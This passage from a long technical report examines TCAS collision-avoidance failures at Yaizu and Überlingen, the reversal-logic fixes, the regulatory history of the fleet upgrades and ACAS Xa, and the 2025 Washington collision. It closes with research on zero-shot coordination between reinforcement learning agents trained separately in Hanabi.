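| 21:35:32 | | Collides at 34,890 ft | Collides at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than a minute before the first advisory and were discussing where it was. The pilots had all had TCAS training, but none had done the simulator exercises in which a crew rehearses a whole flight together. The copilot, who twice drew attention to the climb advisory, had no official function on the flight.

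The controller was working alone at two workstations on different radio frequencies and was also dealing with a delayed Airbus. A colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that the company had tolerated for years. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone the controller in Zurich, without success. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to consult the responsible controller first.

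BFU lists the late instruction to descend and the crew's decision to follow it as the immediate causes. It also lists systemic causes, including how aviation had introduced TCAS. The rules and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's ambiguous wording had led regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the procedure differently.

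### Compatible advisories, incompatible rankings

In both events the advisories were compatible throughout. Whenever both aircraft had an RA, one was upward and the other downward, and each later RA strengthened the original choice. This fits Asmar's 2013 statement that there were no known cases of incompatible coordinated advisories, though that statement is old and predates the use of ACAS Xa.

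At Überlingen, the two crews had incompatible priorities. One crew put the advisory above its clearance from air traffic control, and the other put the controller's instruction above the advisory. Of the four possible combinations of priorities, only this one was dangerous.

| | Boeing follows its advisory and descends | Boeing stays at its cleared height |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows its advisory and climbs** | Safe | Safe, with the Tupolev above |
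| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Safe, with the Tupolev about 1,100 ft below |

The figure in the last cell is based on the height of the collision, 1,110 ft below the level where both aircraft began. If the Boeing had stayed at that level and the Tupolev had flown the path it did, they would have missed each other comfortably. So the crews would have survived if both had trusted the controller or both had trusted TCAS.

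One ranking was still better than the other. In this table, climbing was safe for the Tupolev whichever ranking the Boeing's crew used, while descending was safe only if the Boeing's crew ignored their own advisory, which the Tupolev's crew could not have counted on.

The protocol also did not include the controllers. The equipment exchanged messages between the aircraft, but nobody had yet activated the function that would have sent RAs to the ground automatically, so a controller learned of an RA only if a pilot reported it. At Yaizu, the first report came ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other. At Überlingen, it came 23 seconds after the first RA, and the controller missed it. Both controllers kept giving instructions without knowing that the aircraft had received RAs.

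### The rule that followed

The Japanese commission issued its final report eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It recommended that ICAO amend its procedures to explicitly require pilots to comply with RAs and to warn of the dangers of manoeuvring against them. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the investigators wanted RAs to take precedence over controllers' instructions, and noted strong parallels between the Japanese near miss and the Überlingen collision.

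BFU came to a similar conclusion in its *Investigation Report May 2004*. It argues that checking with the controller after an RA would defeat the purpose of TCAS, because there may be too little time left to manoeuvre. In its view, the only acceptable procedure is to follow the advisory at once and tell the controller.

ICAO then rewrote its rules. Under the present version, set out in *ACAS: Guidance for Controllers* (2025), pilots must follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA.

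The ban on opposite manoeuvres matters because a crew may have a good reason for not obeying an RA fully, such as a stall warning, which takes priority. A crew that can't climb as instructed may still be able to stay level, so the other aircraft's descent still helps. If the crew descends instead, it cancels out the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The ACAS II Bulletin adds that pilots must follow the RA even when they believe they can see the other aircraft.

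Once a pilot reports an RA or leaves a clearance to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". A pilot who receives a contrary instruction gives the standard reply, "unable, TCAS RA".

*ACAS: Guidance for Controllers* justifies giving TCAS priority over the controller mainly on the grounds that TCAS has more accurate height data than the controller's radar and a more current picture of the threat. A simpler benefit is that each crew now knows which instruction the other should be following.

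Even when one crew knows what the other should do, the other may not do it. In February 2004, nineteen months after Überlingen, analysts found another event in France with a similar sequence. A safe system therefore also needed a way to recover when a crew manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

### Why the systems did not reverse in time

Unlike its predecessor, version 6.04a, TCAS II version 7.0 could reverse a resolution advisory (RA) when both aircraft had TCAS. Its designers added this ability partly for cases where pilots did not follow their RAs. At Überlingen, the Tupolev was already descending against its RA. A reversal would have told it to descend and the Boeing to climb, but TCAS did not issue one.

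Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, explains why. The report comes from a EUROCONTROL project to correct the flaw, which European analysts had found in early 2000 and labelled SA01. It has two closely related forms:

- **SA01a** occurs when both aircraft have working TCAS and have coordinated their RAs. One pilot then manoeuvres against the advisory, and the reversal comes too late or not at all.
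- **SA01b** occurs when only one aircraft can issue RAs, because the other has no TCAS or has it on standby or set to traffic warnings only. The other aircraft moves in the same direction as the RA, and again the reversal is late or missing. Analysts recognised this form in version 7.0 only in the second half of 2002, although they had seen the same scenario with version 6.04a in 1995.

In the typical case, two aircraft are converging at the same height. One begins a late descent on a controller's instruction just as the other receives a resolution advisory (RA) to descend, so both descend together.

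Three features of version 7.0 hindered a reversal in SA01a. One was the priority rule, which allowed only the priority aircraft to start a reversal. The two computers may measure the encounter slightly differently, so the other aircraft's computer sometimes detected the need for a reversal but could not start one.

A height condition also blocked reversals when the aircraft were close in height. An aircraft with an RA to descend could switch to a climb only if it was already at least 100 ft above the other. Two aircraft descending side by side may not meet that condition until they have passed each other. In one simulated encounter, the reversal came 2 seconds after the closest approach.

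The remaining problem was that the computer always calculated as if its own pilot was obeying the current RA. Before reversing the RA, it compared the gaps it predicted with and without a reversal. If two airliners are descending at the same height and one has a climb RA, its computer predicts a comfortable gap from the climb and does not reverse the RA, even if the pilot keeps descending.

In SA01b there is no partner to coordinate with, so the priority rule is irrelevant. A height condition again prevented a reversal, because version 7.0 allowed none while the aircraft were within 100 ft of each other vertically. Chabert attributes this restriction to an oversight in an earlier change and finds no operational reason for it.

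Analysts estimated that an aircraft in European airspace would experience SA01a about once in every 210,000 flight hours. Chabert lists six real occurrences in 2001 and 2002, including Yaizu and Überlingen. Yaizu may not belong on the list. It had the same geometry, but the ACAS II Bulletin says that both aircraft had version 6.04a, so it was not a failure of version 7.0's reversal logic.

### From CP112 to CP112E

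In 2000 the analysts proposed a fix called CP112, which relaxed the height condition and let a computer detect that its own aircraft was moving against its RA. But CP112 kept the priority rule, so the computer could start a reversal only if the disobedient pilot was in the priority aircraft. In the other aircraft, the computer could detect the problem but not reverse the RA. Since either aircraft is equally likely to have the lower address that gives priority, CP112 could help in only half the SA01a cases.

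Chabert's team rejected abolishing the priority rule because such a large change could have caused problems with aircraft still using versions 6.04a and 7.0. Instead, they looked for something the priority aircraft could detect by itself, even when its own pilot was responding correctly.

The revised fix, CP112E, uses the predicted vertical gap at the closest approach. The priority aircraft's computer can reverse if both aircraft are climbing or both descending, each at more than 1,000 ft per minute, and this gap is below 120 ft. The computer uses the most pessimistic estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed. The condition must hold in at least two of the last three one-second cycles, so that a single bad measurement cannot trigger a reversal.

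CP112E keeps the check on the pilot of the computer's own aircraft and corrects the accompanying prediction. If an aircraft has an RA to climb but is descending at more than 1,200 ft per minute, the computer now predicts that the descent will continue. Together, the two checks cover encounters in which either aircraft has priority. Using the predicted gap also helps with SA01b because it requires no cooperation from the other aircraft.

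Reversing too readily is also dangerous. Kuchar and Drumm point out that only a few seconds may remain, and that a delayed response to a reversal can bring the aircraft closer together. Version 7.0 already had this problem in a third form of the flaw, SA01c, in which both pilots obeyed and an unnecessary reversal disrupted their manoeuvres. In one simulated example, the reversal reduced the distance between the passing aircraft from more than 400 ft to less than 100 ft.

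CP112E therefore makes reversals easier in some situations and harder in others. For SA01a and SA01b, it waits at least 10 seconds after the first RA before reversing, to give the crews time to respond, and does not reverse in the last 4 seconds. For SA01c, it blocks a reversal that would come both too soon after the first RA and too late to work.

### What the tests of CP112E found

Chabert's team simulated the fix on two sets of encounters. ICAO's standard set is a demanding test of the reversal logic but does not represent any real airspace. The European set came from French and British radar data. The table gives the risk ratios when aircraft report their height in 25 ft steps.

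| Encounters and pilots | Version 7.0 in both | CP112 in both | CP112E in one | CP112E in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, both pilots obey | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| ICAO, one pilot does not | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| European, both pilots obey | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| European, one pilot does not | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.168 |

When one pilot did not obey, CP112E cut the risk by 36% in the ICAO encounters and 12% in the European ones. The European figure is probably the better guide to real traffic, because that set has a more realistic number of encounters that need a reversal. Even with CP112E, disobedience remained about seven times as dangerous as obedience in both sets.

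Fitting CP112E to only one of the two aircraft gave at least half the benefit of fitting it to both, and worked better than fitting the original CP112 to both. An airline could therefore benefit from upgrading before others did.

The team also replayed four real SA01a encounters, including Überlingen. In each, CP112E reversed more than 10 seconds before the closest approach, whichever aircraft had priority. In a Belgian case from July 2001, version 7.0 had reversed 1 second before the closest approach, and the aircraft passed 108 ft apart. CP112E reversed 14 seconds before the closest approach, leaving a gap of 635 ft. With the addresses swapped, it reversed 12 seconds before, and the gap was 520 ft.

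One group of simulated pilots did slightly worse with CP112E. They climbed or descended at 3,700 ft per minute, far faster than instructed, and then responded sluggishly to reversals. When such a pilot met one who did not obey, CP112E raised the risk ratio in the European set from 0.088 to 0.090, or from 0.099 to 0.106 with coarser height reports. The increases came from two and five encounters respectively, so they are weak evidence of a general problem, but they do show that the benefit of a reversal depends on how the crew flies it.

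The team that designed the fix ran these tests, which assumed that TCAS tracked the other aircraft perfectly. A group of experts at the American standards body RTCA later assessed the proposal too, as *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar) describes. The fix eventually reached aircraft in version 7.1 of TCAS II.

### Lost and false signals

Obeying the advisory is a good rule only if the advisory is based on sound information, which a radio link does not always supply. At Yaizu, the DC-10's TCAS stopped receiving the 747's signals 2 seconds before the aircraft passed each other. The advisory ended and the 747 disappeared from the display. The signals returned a second later, too late for a new advisory. Although the loss happened when the aircraft were closest, it probably made no difference because the crew was already flying by eye.

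Ordinary traffic can cause interference. TCAS shares its two frequencies with the radars that controllers use, and replies from several transponders can overlap and become garbled. According to Kuchar and Drumm, each TCAS unit counts the others nearby and lowers its transmitting power accordingly, to try to keep every transponder from spending more than 2% of its time answering TCAS. But a unit that lowered its power too far would detect threats too late, so the reduction is limited, and transponders in crowded airspace can exceed 2%.

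Wrong data is harder to deal with than missing data. If an aircraft reports the wrong height, another aircraft's TCAS may choose a climb when a descent would have been better. Coordination gives some protection, because the complement message still sends the two aircraft in opposite directions, although they may have to cross each other's height. Coordination gives no protection against an RA for an aircraft that does not exist. The crew cannot quickly recognise such an RA as false, and the rule adopted after Überlingen requires them to follow it. The manoeuvre may then take them towards real traffic, which their TCAS would have to treat as a new threat.

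## What happened while fleets were only partly upgraded

The reversal fix that followed Überlingen reached aircraft in version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose standard dates from 2008. By then thousands of aircraft carried version 7.0, and some American ones still had version 6.04a. Aircraft with old and new logic have shared airspace after every upgrade, so each version has had to work with earlier ones that lacked its improvements.

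### Thirty years of overlapping versions

Accidents led to the first requirements to carry TCAS. The US Congress made TCAS II compulsory for some aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. A 1996 collision in India between two aircraft without TCAS killed 349 people and helped persuade ICAO to propose a worldwide rule. The table follows the history in EUROCONTROL's guide.

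| Version | Main changes | Who had to carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.04a (1993) | Fewer nuisance alerts, especially at low altitude and when an aircraft was about to level off | United States: airliners with room for more than 30 passengers, from December 1993 |
| 7.0 (1999) | Reversals between two equipped aircraft, better handling of several threats, finer height tracking, less radio interference | Europe: larger aircraft from January 2000, smaller ones from January 2005 |
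| 7.1 (2008) | More dependable reversals, and "Level off" in place of "Adjust vertical speed" | Europe: new aircraft from March 2012, all others from December 2015 |
| ACAS Xa (2018) | Logic computed by optimisation, with use of ADS-B position broadcasts | Nobody, but ICAO accepted it as an alternative to version 7.1 in November 2022, and Europe did so in March 2025 |

ICAO also required version 7.1, but later than Europe did. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, gives ICAO's dates as January 2014 for new installations and January 2017 for existing ones. Individual countries can set different rules for their own airspace. In April 2025 the United States still allowed versions 6.04a, 7.0 and 7.1 in its airspace, so aircraft using 6.04a, which dates from 1993, can still meet aircraft using 7.1, which dates from 2008. The exception is at cruising levels where controllers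 separate aircraft by only 1,000 ft. Aircraft there need version 7.0 or 7.1 because 6.04a gives too many unnecessary advisories.

Europe allowed much less overlap. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the European rules, wanted every aircraft in the airspace to have the same version, so it made this a condition of entry. The Swedish Transport Agency had suggested putting the requirement in the rules for airlines instead. According to EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010), that would have bound only European operators, and foreign aircraft could have kept flying with version 7.0.

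### What a single upgraded aircraft gains

Most of these changes alter what a unit does for its own crew, so an airline benefits even if nobody else upgrades. A crew with version 6.04a gets fewer nuisance alerts whatever the other aircraft carries. Finer height tracking needs a transponder on the other aircraft that reports in 25 ft steps, but does not depend on its TCAS. Lower interference helps all nearby aircraft, including those with old units, because they share the same frequencies.

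The benefit of the reversals introduced in version 7.0 depended much more on the other aircraft's equipment. Because of the priority rule, an upgraded aircraft gained nothing from them whenever the other aircraft had priority and was still using version 6.04a.

Version 7.1 removed much of that dependence, as Chabert's simulations of a single upgraded aircraft had suggested. EUROCONTROL's guide says version 7.1's reversal logic works in encounters with aircraft that have version 7.0, version 6.04a or no TCAS. NBAA (2012), the American business aviation association, told its members that version 7.1 was fully compatible with every TCAS version then in use. Compatibility here means that the units can coordinate, but the pair may still lack some of the newer version's protection.

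### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

The other major change in version 7.1 was to the words that crews hear. Chabert and Drévillon (2008), in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, a study for EUROCONTROL, report that two thirds of all RAs in European airspace told crews only to climb or descend more slowly.

TCAS version 6.04a announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Some pilots misheard this as "climb" or "descend" and did the opposite of the instruction. Version 7.0 replaced both announcements with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which removed the misleading words but did not tell the crew which way to adjust.

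The cockpit display could make matters worse. It marks in green the vertical speeds that the crew should fly. For an RA to climb, the green area is above zero and the pilot pulls up. A crew climbing at 3,000 ft per minute with an RA to slow to 1,000 also sees green above zero, but the pilot has to lower the nose. Pilots who had learned to fly towards the green side of zero could easily pull up instead.

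An encounter in French airspace in 2003 shows how this could endanger two aircraft. One Airbus A320 was level at 27,000 ft, and another was climbing towards 26,000 ft at about 3,300 ft per minute. As the climbing aircraft passed 25,300 ft, its TCAS advised the crew to slow the climb to 1,000 ft per minute. They instead increased it to more than 6,000 ft per minute. TCAS then called for a descent, but the climbing aircraft overshot its assigned height by 1,200 ft, and the level aircraft received an RA to climb. The two aircraft passed 300 ft apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. In a simulation with the correct response, the climbing aircraft levelled off normally and the other crew received no RA.

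Several European airlines checked their flight data and found that crews had unintentionally responded the wrong way to nearly 5% of initial "Adjust vertical speed" RAs. In 2004 and 2005, investigators identified 15 cases in French airspace in which an aircraft also went through its assigned height. Chabert and Drévillon concluded that better training would help but could not prevent every error.

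Version 7.1 therefore replaced the four possible target speeds (0, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ft per minute) with a single target of zero, announced as "Level off, level off". Levelling off is sometimes a stronger response than needed, but crews do it on every flight and the words leave little doubt about the direction.

The change works even if only one aircraft has it, because the messages between aircraft stay the same. It makes the crew more likely to fly the manoeuvre that the other aircraft's system already relies on. In the French encounter, a correct response by the climbing crew alone would have protected both aircraft.

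### Boeing's objections

When EASA consulted in 2010 on making version 7.1 compulsory, it received 175 comments. Boeing supported the new reversal logic as an "incremental safety benefit", but opposed "Level off" and asked EASA to make the upgrade optional.

Boeing mainly argued that the display was causing the wrong responses. It associated them with aircraft that showed RA guidance only on the vertical speed indicator, and knew of no similar problem on aircraft that showed it on the primary flight display, as its current models did. EASA replied that European records included wrong responses on aircraft with each kind of display, so the vertical speed indicator was not the only cause. But EASA gave no error rates for each display, so Boeing could still have been right that the primary flight display was safer.

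Boeing also warned that levelling off could require unnecessarily aggressive manoeuvres and injure passengers, and that it could trigger further RAs when the aircraft's planned climb or descent paths were already safely apart. EASA answered that the manoeuvres would be no stronger than those existing RAs could require, and that levelling off should reduce unwanted RAs in other aircraft. Version 7.0 could already require a vertical speed of zero. But a crew that would previously have slowed to 1,000 ft per minute now has to change its vertical speed by more, so Boeing's concern was reasonable for individual encounters.

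Boeing also objected to the cost, since airlines might soon have to pay again for the next round of changes to ACAS and ADS-B. EASA rejected an optional upgrade because its evidence suggested that voluntary adoption would bring only limited safety gains. A plausible economic reason is that an airline pays the whole cost of an upgrade, but part of the benefit goes to people in other airlines' aircraft.

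### How much the speed of the upgrade mattered

Chabert and Drévillon tried to measure how much collision risk a slow transition would add. They simulated the risk with 0% to 100% of aircraft upgraded, in steps of 1%. They then applied the results month by month to 15 scenarios running from 2009 to 2020. To make the simulated pilots realistic, they had 20% of them ignore their RAs and 2% respond the wrong way to initial "Adjust vertical speed" RAs.

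The gain in this table is the number of collisions expected by 2020 with no upgrade, divided by the number expected under each timetable. Both numbers include only collisions caused by the two faults that version 7.1 corrects. In a "late rush", most airlines upgrade in the last months before the deadline. According to the study, this timetable is closest to what happened in earlier upgrades.

| Timetable | First collision expected by | Gain by 2020 |
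|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | September 2011 | 1.0 |
| New aircraft only, from 2009 | May 2012 | 1.7 |
| Whole fleet, 2011 to 2013, late rush | November 2011 | 2.3 |
| Whole fleet, 2009 to 2013, late rush | July 2012 | 2.6 |
| Whole fleet, 2009 to 2013, at a steady pace | October 2015 | 3.4 |
| Whole fleet, 2009 to 2011, at a steady pace | March 2017 | 3.7 |
| Whole fleet at once, January 2009 | October 2018 | 4.3 |

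Upgrading steadily instead of at the last minute raised the gain from 2.6 to 3.4 with the same start date and deadline. Fitting version 7.1 only to new aircraft brought "only very limited benefits", in the study's words. That seems a little harsh, because the gain was still 1.7, or about 41% fewer expected collisions, compared with 77% fewer for upgrading the whole fleet immediately. But most of that benefit came late, and fitting only new aircraft delayed the first expected collision by just eight months.

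The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought the study overstated the danger. Chabert and Drévillon had estimated that the two faults would cause one collision in Europe every three years. The FAA accepted their estimate of how often the reversal fault occurred, since American data showed a similar rate, but disagreed about how often such an event would end in a collision.

The European analysts had based their estimate on the average distances by which aircraft missed each other in eight known events, about 0.8 nautical miles horizontally and 223 ft vertically. An analysis for the FAA looked at how the distances varied and concluded that the European figure for near mid-air collisions was 8 to 16 times too high. The FAA's own estimate was one collision about every 21 years.

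The FAA also pointed out that almost eight years had passed since Überlingen without another such collision. If collisions happened at random, the chance of a gap that long would be about 7% at the European estimate of one every three years on average, and about 69% at the American estimate of one every 21 years. The gap therefore supports the American estimate but does not rule out the European one. EASA replied that American airspace was different, and that only luck had prevented a collision in several serious incidents.

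The FAA and EASA also disagreed about the remedy. The FAA cited an RTCA study in which version 7.1 was only 1.1 to 1.6 times as effective as version 7.0 when one crew did not respond. Chabert's simulations of the reversal fix gave improvements in the same range. With version 7.0, having both crews comply was 4 to 40 times as effective as having only one comply. On those figures, better compliance would help more than new software. EASA replied that earlier efforts to improve how crews responded had made little difference to the number of errors.

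Airlines were more worried about the timetable. EASA had proposed March 2014 as the deadline for existing aircraft. Lufthansa said about 180 of its aircraft had units that could not take the new software. It expected to receive only three or four replacements a month, so the work would take more than four years. The International Air Transport Association estimated that upgrading half the world's fleet would cost at least €870 million.

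EASA moved the deadline to 1 December 2015, choosing the start of the month to avoid a major holiday period. That was almost two years later than the slowest full upgrade in the 2008 study. By the study's estimates, Europe probably gave up a substantial part of the possible benefit, although the loss would be much smaller in absolute terms if the FAA's estimate of the risk was right.

### How ACAS Xa was let in

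European rules initially excluded ACAS Xa because they required version 7.1. An aircraft equipped only with ACAS Xa could not have entered European airspace, however well the system performed. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed accepting either system.

ACAS Xa had to interoperate with TCAS II version 7.1, using the common coordination rules in ED-264. It also had to suit European traffic. In tests, a unit built to the original 2018 standard generally performed better than TCAS II but had several deficiencies in European airspace. The developers changed the algorithm, and EUROCONTROL found the new version suitable in its 2022 validation. ICAO had accepted the 2018 version, so international approval alone would not have caught these deficiencies.

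In the simulations that EASA cites, the risk ratio was 4.9% with version 7.1 and 4% with ACAS Xa, a fall of about 18% in near mid-air collisions from an already low level. EASA adds that the improvement depends on pilots following their RAs promptly and on the fleet carrying ACAS Xa.

In the early years of an upgrade, mixed pairs would be far more common than pairs of ACAS Xa aircraft. If one aircraft in five had ACAS Xa and they met at random, both would have it in 4% of encounters and only one would in 32%. The evidence on mixed pairs therefore matters more at this stage than the headline figure. In simulations by Asmar and by EUROCONTROL, mixed pairs were about as safe overall as two TCAS aircraft, but EUROCONTROL's simulations also showed the weakness at middle altitudes.

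EASA considered making ACAS Xa compulsory but decided against it because the small safety benefit did not justify the high cost of refitting every aircraft. EASA instead drafted a regulation that defines ACAS II to include both ACAS Xa and TCAS II version 7.1. Because there is no deadline for replacing TCAS II, aircraft using either system may share airspace indefinitely.

Mixed fleets also affect air traffic controllers. More than 12 European air traffic control organisations show RAs on controllers' screens, and five of them use detailed information that ACAS Xa encodes differently. EASA estimated that each of the five would need 400 to 800 hours of work to adapt its system. An organisation that could not or would not do this would have to switch off the RA display, and its controllers would lose information that the controllers at Yaizu and Überlingen had also lacked.

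There was little operating experience to check the simulations against. In 2023, EASA knew of no fleet equipped with ACAS Xa. In April 2025, a month after Europe allowed the system, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. Some components still needed approval, and it was unclear when manufacturers would have equipment to sell.

### Aircraft outside the scheme

The European requirement applies to crewed civil aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or can carry more than 19 passengers. It leaves out most light aircraft, many small jets and all helicopters. A 2006 study cited by EUROCONTROL estimated that fitting TCAS II to helicopters could cut their collision rate by a factor of two to three.

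The rule also does not cover military aircraft, but European military authorities have voluntarily agreed to equip their transport aircraft, and Germany requires TCAS on all military transports in its airspace. This followed a 1997 collision off Namibia between two military transports without TCAS, which killed 33 people.

Some American aircraft carry TCAS I, a simpler system that warns of traffic but gives no RAs and cannot coordinate with TCAS II. A fully equipped aircraft can also be temporarily without RAs. In the 2010 consultation, a European airlines' association said crews select traffic warnings only in some situations, such as after an engine failure or near parallel runways less than 1,200 ft apart. European rules require the equipment to be on board for every flight, but they allow aircraft to fly for a limited time with a broken unit.

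A failed transponder is more dangerous, because it can remove an aircraft from the scheme without anyone noticing. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet were flying towards each other at the same height over Mato Grosso, Brazil. Both had TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working and its crew did not know. The 737's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, whose own TCAS had automatically gone into standby. They collided, and all 154 people on the 737 died. Official records would have counted both aircraft as equipped, although neither had any protection from the other. ACAS Xa includes an alert for a transponder that unexpectedly goes into standby.

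### The collision near Washington in January 2025

Working equipment may also give no RA near the ground. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport to land collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile southeast of the airport, according to testimony by the American transport accident board on its final report (NTSB, 2026). All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

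The jet had TCAS II, but it collided with the helicopter about 300 ft above the river. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 ft, partly because an instruction to descend there could send an aircraft into the ground. It can still display traffic warnings, but it stops announcing them aloud below 500 ft. So fitting TCAS II to the helicopter would not have produced a coordinated climb and descent at that height.

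NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the board, concludes that ACAS Xa would have given better alerts than TCAS II and could safely issue RAs closer to the ground than present limits allow. AVbrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that a newer system would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, instead of the one second or so they had. The article calls this system ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, so it may have meant ACAS Xa.

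Eight seconds of warning would have helped but might not have been enough. If the alert had been an RA and the crew had responded in the standard way, starting after 5 seconds and accelerating upwards at ¼ g, the jet would have moved only about 36 ft from its original path in the remaining 3 seconds. A faster response could have moved it further. Under the present height limits, however, the alert would have been a traffic warning, and the crew would have had to find the helicopter and choose a manoeuvre themselves.

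ADS-B might have warned the crews earlier. Aircraft use ADS-B Out to broadcast their position and ADS-B In to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. AVbrief reports that the jet had no ADS-B In and that the helicopter's ADS-B Out was not working. Even with a receiver, the jet could not have picked up a direct broadcast from the helicopter, although American ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with receivers. Unlike the reversal logic in version 7.1, ADS-B In depends for much of its benefit on what the other aircraft transmits.

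Better equipment would not have removed the other causes. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists flawed airspace design and safety management failures as the main ones. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to the path of landing aircraft. The helicopter was flying above the route's published altitude, and its crew missed part of a controller's message because another transmission blocked it.

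| What went wrong | What newer equipment could have changed |
|---|---|
| The helicopter route ran close to the landing path | Nothing |
| The helicopter was too high for its route | Nothing directly, though an earlier warning might have led its crew to move away |
| A radio transmission blocked a message to the helicopter | Nothing, though traffic alerts do not depend on the controller's radio |
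| The crews had too little warning | ACAS X or working ADS-B could have given them more |
| TCAS II could not issue an RA at that height | ACAS Xa could have helped only with a lower height limit |

Later investigations also looked beyond the equipment. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that an Army investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, published in November 2026, says that the FAA and the Army had not adequately addressed long-standing weaknesses before the collision, and that some of the hazards remain.

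The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft already subject to TCAS rules, and that existing ones be refitted. EASA had rejected a compulsory refit three years earlier. EASA relied on the average improvement across European traffic, whereas the NTSB was responding to a collision at a height where TCAS II helps least. A refit would do more to prevent another such collision if regulators also lowered the height limits and helicopters carried compatible equipment.

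It is unclear how much of this will happen. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB*, an AVweb article, that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the FAA's position on requiring ADS-B In. One bill before Congress would set up a committee to recommend which aircraft should carry ACAS Xa. The NTSB says this would not fully implement its own proposal. Negotiations over air safety legislation were still going on in October 2026.

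## Experiments with separately trained reinforcement learning agents

Makers of collision avoidance systems agree on coordination messages before their equipment meets in the air. Reinforcement learning experiments, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, can show what happens without such an agreement. Researchers train agents separately and then pair them for the first time. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a test for AI.

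In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own. The pair tries to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of a few hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The pair loses a life for each wrong play and, in the usual scoring, gets zero if it loses all three.

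In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green reveals only the card's colour, unless the players share a convention. If both treat a colour hint as a request to play the card, the same hint also conveys that request. Programmers wrote conventions of this kind into some early Hanabi programs. Agents that learn through self-play develop their own, which can be very odd. In one pair from 2020, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

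*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested 12 agents trained with what was then the leading method. They averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. The agents differed only in their random starting points and some details of their neural networks, so even agents from one developer could fail to coordinate.

### Other-play

Other-play changes self-play so that an agent gains nothing from arbitrary choices. It works as follows:

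1. The developer lists the relabellings that leave the task unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, the computer draws a relabelling for each agent separately. A card that looks red to one agent may look blue to the other.
3. The agents play and learn from their joint score as usual. A private code such as "red means discard" now fails, because the partner sees a different colour.
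4. After training, the agents play without relabelling.

The effect appears in a game with ten levers, where two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the other gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Random relabelling lowers the average score from those nine levers to 0.11 in training too, so the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, which they can always identify.

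In Hanabi, adding other-play to the 2020 method raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an extra training task instead, predicting whether each card was playable, raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07. The best of these agents also played with 20 members of a board game club and averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent. The games with people used a more lenient scoring rule, so their scores are not comparable with the cross-play scores.

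Developers who use other-play must agree on the method and on which relabellings to include, and omitting one can leave arbitrary conventions in place. One Hanabi agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot disrupt that convention, because the convention treats every colour alike. In a cooking game, developers relabelled the ingredients but not positions in the kitchen. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents had built conventions around fixed positions. When each agent saw the kitchen centred on itself, other-play scored 116.8 in cross-play, compared with 47 in earlier work.

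Even with a complete list of a game's symmetries, other-play may leave several equally good solutions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each pull one of two levers, twice. Each round, they gain 1 point for matching and lose 1 for not matching. In the first round they can only guess. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either rule earns an average of 0.5 points over the game. Other-play can produce either rule, but a player who repeats and a player who switches average −0.5 points when paired.

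Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by training up to 32 policies and choosing among them with a scoring function that every developer shares. The function is arbitrary, so the developers have to agree on an additional convention. The researchers concede that this defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, but it may be acceptable where a central authority can choose the function for everyone. Aircraft similarly use transponder addresses to break ties.

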